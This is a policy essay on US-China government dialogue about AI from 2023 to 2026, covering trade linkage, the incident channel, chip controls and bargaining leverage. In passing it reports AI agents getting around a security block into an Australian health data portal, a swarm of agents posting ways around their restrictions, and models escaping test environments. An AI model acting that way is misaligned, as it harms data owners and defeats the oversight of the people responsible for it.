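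A bargain would work better for steps that leave a public record. Beijing could issue a regulation requiring Chinese AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments could make regular test calls on the AI incident channel. Washington could confirm that the regulation had been issued, much as it does with an order scheduling a chemical, but it would know little about enforcement, as with precursor controls. The rules would also need frequent revision, as the lists of controlled chemicals do.

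What Washington would offer in return is a bigger problem. The obvious concession is to loosen its chip controls, which Beijing has long opposed. Washington's concessions on fentanyl, such as letting a Chinese police laboratory buy American equipment and cutting a tariff on Chinese goods, did not add to the supply of the drug. But advanced chips would help Chinese companies build and run more capable models, which could add to the risks that the talks are meant to reduce.

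A supporter of such a trade could reply that a Chinese laboratory short of chips may skimp on safety tests, so extra chips could make its models safer. That is possible, but Washington could not easily check that the laboratory used the extra chips for testing. Selling only older chips would reduce the danger, but it would also make the trade less valuable to Beijing, because both the danger and the value depend on how much the chips can do.

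Washington also could not recover chips once they were running in a Chinese data centre, whereas it could return the forensic institute to its blacklist by a majority vote. Remote access to chips outside China would be a safer concession, because the provider could switch it off if Beijing stopped cooperating. Washington could offer to relax its November 2026 limits on such access, though the access would help Chinese companies build stronger models while it lasted.

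Tariff relief would avoid the problem, since lower tariffs on toys and appliances do little to advance Chinese AI. It was also the main American concession in the fentanyl bargain from 2025. But the Supreme Court's ruling showed that a president may lose control of a tariff partway through a bargain, so any tariff Washington offered to cut in return for AI cooperation would need a firmer legal basis. Whether Washington should offer anything depends on how much more it wants the talks than Beijing does.

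## Where the AI talks of 2023 to 2026 sit in the relationship

American and Chinese officials held their first government session on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and their second in New York in September 2026. Diplomats and White House officials ran the Geneva talks, and AI was the only subject. In New York, trade negotiators discussed AI at a meeting about tariffs. Making trade negotiators responsible for AI revived the talks after 28 months, but it also tied the talks to trade negotiations that could break down over other issues.

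| Date | AI talks or statement | Who ran it | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Agreement at Woodside to hold government talks | Biden and Xi | Military contacts and drug cooperation |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | White House and State Department officials, Chinese foreign ministry | Nothing |
| November 2024 | Lima statement on nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi | A last meeting on the whole relationship |
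| May 2026 | Agreement in Beijing to hold government talks | Trump and Xi | Trade deals and two economic boards |
| 20 September 2026 | AI session in New York | Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng | Tariffs and the trade truce |
| 24 September 2026 | AI dialogue and AI incident channel | Trump and Xi | Seven other items, from tariffs to pandas |
| 19 November 2026 | Spoken agreement in Shenzhen on human control | Trump and Xi | Trade, drugs and Taiwan |
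| 27 November 2026 | AI session, confirmed beforehand | Unclear | Unclear |

### Woodside and Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI. Beijing listed the AI talks alongside the military contacts and drug cooperation that it was about to restore. The presidents set no date for the talks, and the first meeting was held six months later.

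The Geneva talks took place on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology on the National Security Council staff, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science ministry and the state planning agency.

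American officials told reporters before the meeting that their policies for protecting technology were not open to negotiation, but the Chinese delegation complained about those policies. The governments then published separate accounts. The American one covered safety and misuse, and the Chinese one called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Neither gave a date for a second meeting.

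On the day of the talks, Biden announced the 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars, along with higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors and solar cells. Beijing protested, but its delegation stayed. This is modest evidence that AI talks can be kept separate from the wider relationship. The Chinese officials could easily have walked out, though they were already in Switzerland and gave up little by staying.

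### The Lima statement and the lapse

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. They affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons and said military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). The United States, Britain and France had made a similar nuclear promise in 2022, and American officials had been urging China to match it.

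The Lima promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither government was known to be planning to hand to a machine. It also leaves both free to use AI in the warning systems that would inform that decision. But both governments included the promise in their written accounts of the meeting, which makes it firmer than anything the presidents have since said about AI and weapons.

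Within weeks, Washington and Beijing escalated their dispute over chips. Washington widened its chip controls in early December 2024, and Beijing retaliated by banning exports to the United States of several critical minerals, including gallium and germanium, as Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* recounts. Neither government withdrew the Lima statement. A declaration is harder to suspend than a meeting, which a government can decline to attend, but it is also harder to tell whether either government is keeping to it.

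The talks stopped without either government announcing a suspension. Officials had not held a second round by the time Biden left office in January 2025, and Trump's negotiators spent much of that year on tariffs. At Busan that October, Xi named AI as one of several promising fields for cooperation, but no AI meeting followed for almost 11 months.

The Geneva talks seem to have lapsed through neglect, as the law enforcement and social dialogues had during Trump's first term. Washington had kept the Geneva talks separate from trade and chips, much as Kerry had wanted for climate, and Beijing had complained but gone along. The separation did not keep the talks going, because they had no deadline and the new administration had other priorities.

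### How AI joined the trade talks

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun confirmed this on 19 May, after Trump had gone home, when asked at a routine briefing. AI was not the main result of the summit for either government. Liu (2026), comparing the two official accounts for the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that Washington "came away advertising deals" and Beijing a "doctrine", meaning the constructive relationship of strategic stability.

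Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai pointed to a change that attracted less attention. The Geneva talks had followed a diplomatic and scientific track, but Reuters now reported that the trade teams were coordinating the AI talks. The analysts thought this was practical, because those teams had a relatively frequent and stable channel after many rounds of tariff talks. They also expected the AI talks to lean towards trade questions, including export controls. That has not happened so far, at least according to Greer, who said the chip controls did not come up in the September talks.

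The two governments took longer to decide what to discuss. In July, Reuters' sources said Bessent would lead the American side in September, but the dates, other participants and agenda were still undecided, according to Quartz (2026). Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of the most advanced models and the protection of intellectual property to come first. The second is a commercial grievance that Washington could have raised in any trade meeting.

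Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng for the session in New York on Sunday 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is almost entirely about trade and mentions AI only in its last sentence. Berkowitz reported that Bessent concentrated on setting up the AI incident channel. Bessent is a former hedge fund manager, Greer is a trade lawyer, and He Lifeng is a former head of China's planning agency. They would have needed specialists to discuss how to test a model, and it is unclear whether any took part.

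Four days later, according to Global Times, China's commerce ministry called the New York session the two countries' first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", which would make the AI talks part of the trade talks. The ministry promised to stay in close touch on follow-up work through the same mechanism.

### Two texts for one dialogue

The presidents gave the dialogue a more independent standing when they launched it. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' sentences on AI, which are nearly identical. Both governments said that the dialogue would cover "risks and benefits" and that they had agreed to establish a channel for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while Beijing said "in November 2026". The governments later confirmed the date as 27 November,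 which fits the Chinese wording better.

The word "next" suggests that both counted the New York session as the first, but Yeni Şafak, citing the American administration, called the November talks the first. If New York was the first session, the dialogue began inside the trade talks and the presidents later gave it a name; otherwise, they created a new dialogue.

The governments also disagreed about what to call the technology, but this did not delay the announcement. On 29 September Trump signed an order requiring the American government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CCTV News reported. He had written that Xi seemed to like the new term. Beijing continued to say "AI". China's foreign ministry did not confirm that Xi liked the new term, but said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

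Beijing's list of eight results, as published by Xinhua, puts the trade consultations fifth and the AI dialogue seventh, between drug enforcement and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta. The AI item does not mention the trade mechanism. The list also separates the AI incident channel from a planned agreement on military crisis communication, which appears in a closing note about the armed forces. The AI channel could therefore stay open if Beijing froze military contacts over Taiwan, though nothing in the text requires it to stay open.

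Chinese ministries have described the arrangement differently. The commerce ministry spoke of its trade mechanism, while Guo, at the foreign ministry, spoke on 28 September of an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". They may just have been describing different stages. But if the AI talks belong to the trade mechanism, a collapse in the tariff negotiations could stop them. If they belong to the foreign ministry, they are run by the ministry that announced the suspensions of August 2022.

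The first item on the Chinese list may matter more to the dialogue than the seventh. It commits the two countries to a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and Guo applied the same principles to the AI dialogue. Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* reported Wang Yi as saying that respect includes respecting each other's core interests, and that fairness means not pursuing "unilateral absolute advantages". By those definitions, an arms sale to Taiwan would violate the principle of respect, and the American effort to stay ahead in AI would violate the principle of fairness.

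Xi made a similar point at the White House, saying that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. US policy is to guard against China in AI, so Beijing already has grounds for leaving the dialogue if it wants to. But it has not made ending that policy a condition for taking part.

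In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), analysts said the summit produced no major breakthroughs but set up working groups that could help stop disputes from escalating. For AI, that depends on whether the groups keep meeting during a dispute, and neither government promises in its text that they will.

### Whether the incident channel works

Accounts differ on whether the channel is running yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said in the CCTV News report of early October that he understood it was. More than a month later, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two governments were still establishing it, according to Sputnik. Bessent negotiated the channel and spoke later, so his account is more reliable. Both could be right if officials had exchanged contact details in September without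 settling what to use them for.

On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the AI incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government is known to have used the channel. It was still mostly a promise when the November dispute began, so the dispute could not really test whether it would survive.

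An incident in Australia shows another limit. CCTV News reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting health data found a way around a security block and entered the data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI noticed only in August and told the Australians by email on 10 September. Had the institute been Chinese, even a perfect line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped in June, because Washington would not have known about the break-in either.

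### The November chip controls

Washington took several steps that autumn that could have angered Beijing. In late October, the US government gave notice that federal civilian agencies must remove and stop buying products made by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). The larger step came on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

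American rules already barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips. Some companies got around this by renting computing capacity in Southeast Asian data centres that had the chips and using it to train their models, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The new rules restrict such rentals. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. How much China loses will depend on enforcement, but Chinese laboratories badly need the computing power that the rules restrict.

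They came after the Republicans lost the midterm elections and during a spying scandal involving the head of Nvidia. Both events strengthened Americans who wanted tighter controls. Chinese officials could tell themselves that Trump was not the driving force. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told Bloomberg that American agencies have "different practices" and that China was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted.

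Beijing protested strongly and threatened countermeasures, but it took none that month. It could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the December 2024 mineral ban expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Soon afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets, which helped meet a pledge from the May summit.

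### What the Shenzhen summit produced

Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that disagreements they could not resolve at once "should be managed constructively", which The Straits Times took as a veiled reference to the new American measures. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The rest of what is known about AI at the summit comes mainly from remarks Trump and Bessent made after returning to Washington.

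In one interview, reported by The Straits Times, Bessent described the agreement on human control in three ways. He said people should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and then that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target in the middle of a battle. The other two probably would not, because a person would already have launched the operation. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

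A recent mistake suggests that the weakest version requires little. CCTV News described a September CNN report about an American patrol on the high seas. An intelligence analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo, and American forces prepared to board the ship as a nuclear threat. An officer then checked the intelligence report and found that AI had helped to write it. People were in charge throughout, so a rule that a human must be involved would have allowed the boarding.

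The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced on 20 November are even vaguer. Trump said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super," according to the American broadcaster NPR, but he did not say when the governments would negotiate any limits. He has also said that the United States opposes "globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA, so it is unclear what limits he could accept.

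These statements show that both leaders still wanted to be seen cooperating on AI three days after the chip rules. But neither government gave up anything by making them, and they would have been easy to make in almost any friendly meeting. A working session where officials compared how they test models would be better evidence of cooperation, since they would have to decide what to reveal.

The governments had confirmed such a session for 27 November, eight days after the summit. It is unclear whether the session took place, who attended, or whether officials held it separately from the trade consultations. Beijing confirmed the date after the chip rules, which still matters somewhat because it could easily have withheld the date in protest.

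### Why the talks survived, and what would test them

The simplest explanation for the AI talks continuing in November is that Beijing was not punishing Washington in any field. In the week after the summit, it also held farm trade talks and kept exporting minerals. The continued AI talks are therefore weak evidence that Beijing treats AI as a separate subject. We can learn whether it does only when it retaliates in another field and leaves the AI talks alone.

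Zhao Minghao of Fudan University explained China's restraint as an effort to protect the trade truce. He told Bloomberg that China was "compartmentalizing" the chip curbs from the truce, while keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. The AI dialogue may also have benefited, because the same negotiators handle it and the truce, but they could later stop both together.

Both leaders also had reasons to want calm that autumn. Trump wanted agreements to announce after losing the midterms, and Xi was preparing for a Communist Party congress in 2027 where he is widely expected to win a fourth term. They were due to meet again within a month. A dispute in a year without summits, or after Xi had secured his new term, might have gone differently.

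China's earlier behaviour is a further reason for caution. When Washington widened the chip controls in December 2024, Beijing restricted mineral exports, which gave it far more leverage than skipping a meeting about AI would have. It has mostly answered American moves on Taiwan by suspending talks, and if Kyodo's sources were right, it also threatened to cancel the September summit over arms for Taiwan. So the AI dialogue may be fairly safe in a dispute over chips, whatever Beijing thinks of it, but much less safe after an arms sale to Taiwan.

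The New York session offers some support for linking AI to trade. The Geneva talks were separate from other negotiations and took place only once, whereas the trade teams held an AI session within about four months of the May summit and then confirmed another. Trade negotiators have urgent reasons to keep meeting, so they can discuss AI at meetings they would hold anyway. But Trump and Xi also met three times in 2026, and frequent summits might have revived the AI talks regardless of who ran them.

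Relations have worsened slightly since Shenzhen. On 30 November three American government bodies warned companies that China's business environment had deteriorated significantly, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington the next day of "malicious smearing", WPXI reported. Trump and Xi are still expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which gives both governments a reason to avoid a larger quarrel before then.

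They will have less reason afterwards. Greer expects to finish an investigation into Chinese industrial overcapacity by the end of the year, and it could lead to new tariffs. A new Congress takes office in January, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats were signalling they would press for stricter controls on advanced chips. The tariff truce and the suspension of the mineral ban expire on 10 January.

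The AI dialogue has no expiry date, so it could outlast the truce. But the September texts schedule no meeting after November, and officials would have to arrange the next one while their tariff negotiations were in trouble. If Beijing brought back the mineral ban and still sent a delegation to discuss AI, that would be much better evidence of separation than anything that happened in November.

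## How unequal interest in AI talks creates leverage

If Washington badly wants the next AI session and Beijing cares little about it, Beijing can ask for something in return for attending. It can also stay away to protest about something else, since it would lose little by doing so. Both kinds of leverage come from the same gap in interest, and a small calculation shows how giving Beijing what it asks for affects each.

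### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that each round of talks brings government A a net gain of 9 and government B a net gain of 1, after each subtracts its own burdens, such as effort and lost secrecy. Without talks, both gain nothing. To split the total of 10 equally, A would transfer 4 to B through a concession such as a lower tariff or a delayed arms sale, leaving each with 5. The transfer is half the difference between the two gains, (9 − 1) ÷ 2, so equal gains would require no transfer.

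B can hold out for a concession even though it would gain 1 per round by attending without one. If it boycotts four rounds, it loses 4 and A loses 36, and if A then gives in, the first concession makes up B's loss. The equal split is an assumption made for convenience. A gains from talks as long as it concedes less than 9 per round, so B might get more than 4 if it is patient, or less if A is stubborn.

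| What happens | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Talks without payment | Gains 9 | Gains 1 |
| Talks with A paying 4 each round | Gains 5 | Gains 5 |
| Suspension, no payment ever agreed | Loses 9 | Loses 1 |
| Suspension, A was paying each round | Loses 5 | Loses 5 |
| Suspension, A had paid everything in advance | Loses 9 | Loses 1 |

Talks are safer from suspension if A makes its concessions gradually than if it makes them all in advance. Suppose a walkout over an arms sale is worth 3 to B as a protest. If A makes a concession every round and stops when the talks stop, B loses 5 by suspending them, so it keeps talking. If A made all its concessions in advance, B keeps them whatever it does and loses only 1 by suspending the talks, so it walks out and A loses 9. The United States made a concession in advance when it removed China's forensic institute from its blacklist in 2023, though it could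 have put the institute back.

A government that refuses to make concessions for talks is as exposed to the other side leaving as one that has already made them. Kerry's rule against trading concessions for climate talks meant that the United States gave up nothing to hold them, but it also gave Beijing no extra reason to stay.

The example leaves out reputation. If A makes concessions to get AI talks, B may start demanding them for talks on nuclear weapons or safety at sea, so A's true loss is greater than 4. If B accepts concessions and then walks out, it will find it harder to get more for attending again. Domestic politics can also change the numbers. An American president who made concessions to Beijing in exchange for talks would face attacks in Congress, and Chinese leaders might look weak if their officials attended a meeting the week after an arms sale.

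The example also assumes that each side knows what the other gains. In reality A can only guess, and B has a reason to understate its gain. If B really gains 9 but claims to gain 1, A makes a concession worth 4 for talks that B wanted just as much, and B ends with 13 while A ends with 5. A can test the claim by refusing to make the concession. If B is bluffing, it may attend anyway, but if A has guessed wrong, A loses 9 for every round that B misses.

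### Who wanted the talks more under Biden

Most of the evidence from 2023 and 2024 suggests that Washington wanted AI talks more than Beijing did. Three months before the Geneva talks, Arati Prabhakar, the director of the White House science office, said "we have to try to work" with Beijing, according to Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that, according to people who attended the talks, a large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegation dismissed the Americans' worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he believed Beijing's level of urgency was "considerably lower than ours".

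Sullivan is not a neutral witness, since he was responsible for the American side. But China's public complaints after Geneva fit his account.

Sullivan also said that Chinese officials view any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Officials who suspect a trap will hold back even if they fear the technology, so how they behaved in Geneva is a poor measure of how much they wanted talks. Sullivan thought that Xi and Wang Yi privately believed AI required some cooperation but expected it to take years.

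American interest in talks then fell. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found it not "particularly interested". Meanwhile, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, some prominent Chinese figures were asking for talks. In January 2026 Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at Davos for the official AI dialogue to resume. The next month Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. Neither was speaking for the government, but Xi had also named AI as a field for cooperation at Busan in October 2025. For about a year, Beijing may have wanted talks more than Washington did.

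### What Beijing gets from talking

Beijing has at least four reasons of its own to attend, and one is to get information. Before the Geneva talks, American officials planned to explain their companies' voluntary commitments and the safety tests that Washington required, according to PBS's *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence*. Such explanations may be worth more to Beijing than China's would be to Washington, because most leading American models are closed, while Chinese companies publish many of theirs for anyone to download and study. Chinese officials who want to know how an OpenAI agent escaped have to rely on what OpenAI publishes or what Washington tells them.

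China also wants the talks because they would signal that it is Washington's equal. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May 2026 that China would welcome exchanges on incidents and testing methods, but would not be "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defined alone. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Chinese think tank, argued that only China and the United States had the capacity to lead the world towards effective AI governance. Washington can satisfy some of this demand just by meeting China on equal terms, which is a much smaller concession than a tariff cut.

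Beijing also wants access to chips. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) suggested that a credible Chinese commitment to AI safety would weaken some of Washington's reasons for restricting chips. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, listed looser controls among Xi's main requests for the September summit. But Beijing evidently wants something besides chips, because it confirmed the next AI session despite the November restrictions, which should have reduced its interest if chips were its main reason for talking. It may still hope for looser controls later.

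The fourth reason is China's plan for global governance. Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as Guo Jiakun repeated in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg thought Xi's call at the White House for human control of AI let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. But a dialogue between two powers is hard to reconcile with China's promises to other countries. Cai warned that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers.

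Whether Beijing gains recognition and looks responsible depends mostly on the dialogue taking place, and much less on what officials say in it. Beijing could therefore be keen to hold meetings but have little interest in making them candid.

### How demand moved in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, revealed Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to break into computer systems. Within weeks American officials were quietly discussing an emergency channel with Beijing, and one told reporters that "we should establish a channel of communication". Beijing said much less in public. When a reporter asked the foreign ministry on 7 May who would lead the Chinese side, a spokesman said he had "no information available at this time", according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. After the summit Bessent counted the planned AI talks among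 its three most important achievements and expected them within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to happen.

The rogue-agent incidents at American laboratories gave Beijing more reason to talk. In the spring, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a defunct German software wiki and posted about 18,000 times, sharing ways around their restrictions. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. Khalid (2026) pointed out in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* that neither incident involved a Chinese model, laboratory or engineer. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing was watching such incidents "very closely" and growing more concerned about loss of control.

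Chinese official statements support Chan. Xi warned of a "loss of control" in June and in July called on countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. In September China's spy chief named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as possible threats to critical infrastructure. A day later China published a new safety framework that covers models deceiving their evaluators, escaping test environments and improving themselves. Chinese officials had treated much of this as theoretical in Geneva two years earlier.

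The same incidents gave Beijing an argument for setting conditions for talks. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, said that substantive talks could begin only after Washington showed that its safety rules worked on its own companies. Boston 25 News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* reported the remark a few days before the New York session. This was a form of linkage, although the condition concerned AI itself. Officials met in New York without any such proof, so either the account was not speaking for the government or Beijing wanted the talks more than it admitted.

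Beijing was interested in talks but not in slowing AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Guo answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reported that a Global Times editorial accused Amodei of trying to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly. The suspicion was understandable, because Amodei's essay also recommended keeping the chip controls and slowing China's progress. The day after Guo's reply, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that there was a "growing need" for cooperation on AI. Beijing can want warnings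 about accidents without wanting limits on the pace of development, particularly while it is behind.

Trump was less consistent. In mid-September he called the danger from AI a "hoax". On September 22 he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, two days after Bessent met He Lifeng in New York to discuss AI. Bessent said Washington had proposed the notification mechanism for AI incidents, so the administration was seeking the channel while the president publicly dismissed the danger it was meant to address.

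In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump was still rejecting global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day he announced joint guardrails with Xi. Frudd reported that he also told Fox News both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". NPR noted that he was under pressure from growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director. His shift looks real but limited, because he accepted rules agreed with Xi but continued to oppose global ones.

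By the end of 2026, Washington was still seeking talks more visibly than Beijing, but the gap was probably smaller than in 2024. One speaker on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) said that if anything united the two countries, it was "mutual anxiety" about what AI could do to their security. In the illustrative example, if B's gain from talks rises from 1 to 6 while A's stays at 9, A's payment falls from 4 to 1.5. More importantly, B would now lose a gain of 6 by walking out, even if A paid nothing.

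### Whether the leader or the follower needs talks more

Chan thinks China has become more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind. A follower has good reason to want talks because it cannot see what the leader is building or control how fast the leader goes, but may suffer from the leader's accidents. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department and now works at CNAS, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". Some heads of Chinese laboratories have said they may never catch up.

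Yet Remler doubts this will persuade Beijing to negotiate. Chinese leaders may well fear an AI that undermines their rule, he said, but it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that they want a negotiated solution from a position of disadvantage. Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, gives a historical reason in *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*. Foreign powers imposed "unequal treaties" on China in the nineteenth century, and Chinese officials remain wary of deals that might lock the country into second-tier status.

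The size of the gap matters too. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said China was close enough to believe it could catch up. A government that expects to bargain from a stronger position in two years has a reason to wait.

Being behind can also help in a negotiation. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing wins easier terms by pleading that it lags the United States. It cites China's entry to the World Trade Organization and the cyber negotiations with Obama, both of which Washington came to see as disadvantaging American companies.

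The opposite view is that the leader needs talks more. It builds the most dangerous systems first, so serious accidents are more likely to begin in its laboratories, and it would then have to persuade its rival that they were accidents. If it wants to slow down, it also needs the follower to slow down. Amodei conceded this when he wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". China Books Review's *Before parity* also argues that the United States has only a narrow window to shape norms before China matches it.

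Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China* goes further and treats the American agenda as a sign of weakness. Before the September summit, the blog notes, Washington wanted help against AI-directed cyberattacks and an end to the copying of its models, while Beijing wanted looser chip controls. The contrast is useful, but the inference is weak because a rich country with many valuable computer systems would want protection from hackers even if it were far ahead in AI. China's request for chips also shows that Beijing lacks something it wants.

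Which government needs the talks more depends on the subject. Beijing has the greater need for warnings about escaped agents at the moment, because the known incidents began with American companies. Washington has the greater need for cooperation on any slowdown, and on any effort to stop criminals misusing Chinese models, which Bessent blames for AI-based attacks. Hugging Face, however, used a Chinese open model to defend itself after the safeguards on closed American models blocked its team. In a 2024 Project Syndicate article, Lucero recommended several targeted bargains on AI instead of one grand bargain. This would also give each government leverage on the items the other needs more.

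### Ways to reduce the leverage

Washington could look less eager for talks. It has tended to announce AI meetings early and with dates, so Beijing can see how much a delay would embarrass Washington. Beijing's noncommittal answer on 7 May did not reveal how much it wanted talks. Trump's scorn for AI risk may even have helped Washington by accident, because a president who calls the danger a hoax seems unlikely to make concessions to discuss it.

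But feigning indifference only works if Washington is prepared to miss meetings, and in the example every missed round harms A nine times as much as it harms B. Chinese officials may also believe the indifference is real and conclude that Bessent cannot deliver what he proposes. The dialogue lapsed after Geneva because nobody in authority was pressing for it, and pretending not to care could make it lapse again.

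Alternative forums reduce the concession that the needier side has to make, because it loses less if official talks stop. If A could get 6 of its 9 elsewhere, the talks would be worth only 3 more to it, and an equal split would require it to concede 1. Track II is the most developed alternative. Sarah Beran, Biden's top China official on the National Security Council, said in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that Washington used Track II meetings to float ideas for restoring the military talks that Beijing had cut off in 2022. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, said that years of quiet Track II work made the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons possible. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology, attended several such discussions in China in the summer of 2026 and found people more candid because they did not have to reach a public consensus.

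These meetings can replace much of an exchange on testing methods, but scholars cannot commit their governments or answer an emergency call. Both of Beran and Shanahan's successes also needed officials to finish the work.

Washington can also work with friendly countries. In mid-November it signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains with nine partners, including Japan, Britain and India. China's foreign ministry responded by objecting to "closed, exclusive groupings", according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Members of such a group can share warnings and tests, but they cannot find out what is happening in Chinese laboratories, and the group gives Beijing another grievance. A UN forum would include China, but Trump's opposition to global regulation makes it an unlikely substitute. Beijing has kept more alternatives open,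 since it has its own organisation and supports the UN.

Either country can reduce the danger by adopting further safety measures without the other's agreement. If American companies had to contain their agents properly and report escapes quickly, Washington would have fewer accidents to explain to Beijing. Over the summer, the administration came to support a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced models. China already inspects training data and algorithms when companies offer AI services to the public, though its new safety framework is only guidance, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

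Stricter rules would cost American companies money and slow them down, and many in Washington fear that China would use the time to catch up. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could verify its promises. This is a much stronger argument against slowing development than against containing agents during tests. Safer American laboratories would also give Beijing less to worry about, and so less reason to talk. I would still start with these measures, because they would be worth having even if the dialogue collapsed.

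Washington could also make the danger plainer to Beijing. Beijing would then have more to gain from the talks, so Washington could offer it less to take part, and Beijing would lose more by walking out. American officials could brief their Chinese counterparts on what went wrong at OpenAI, or on how a model like Mythos finds weaknesses in a hospital network. As with any exchange on testing, this would reveal some of what American models can do. Some in China already think that sharing safety data is a ruse to steal technology secrets, or that American laboratories use safety to control everyone else's development.

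A frightened government may also decide to build the same capability faster. Chinese scientists are more likely than American officials to be believed, and some are already warning about the risks. Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, wrote that the catastrophic risks were "growing by the day". But Washington cannot control what they say, and promoting them too openly could damage their standing at home.

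## Cold War risk-reduction arrangements that survived crises

Between 1963 and 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union made four risk-reduction arrangements for their armed forces. All four outlasted the Soviet Union, with Russia taking over the Soviet side. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* calls the planned AI line a hotline, after the oldest arrangement, but the later agreements resemble it more closely in some ways.

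| Arrangement | When governments use it | Who handles it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Emergencies, chiefly fast-moving military crises | Operators working for the two leaders | Tested daily; 20 messages in the 1967 war |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | A possible accidental detonation, unidentified objects on warning systems, some missile launches | Leaders by hotline, or diplomats if less urgent | Uses unclear; consultations when both agree |
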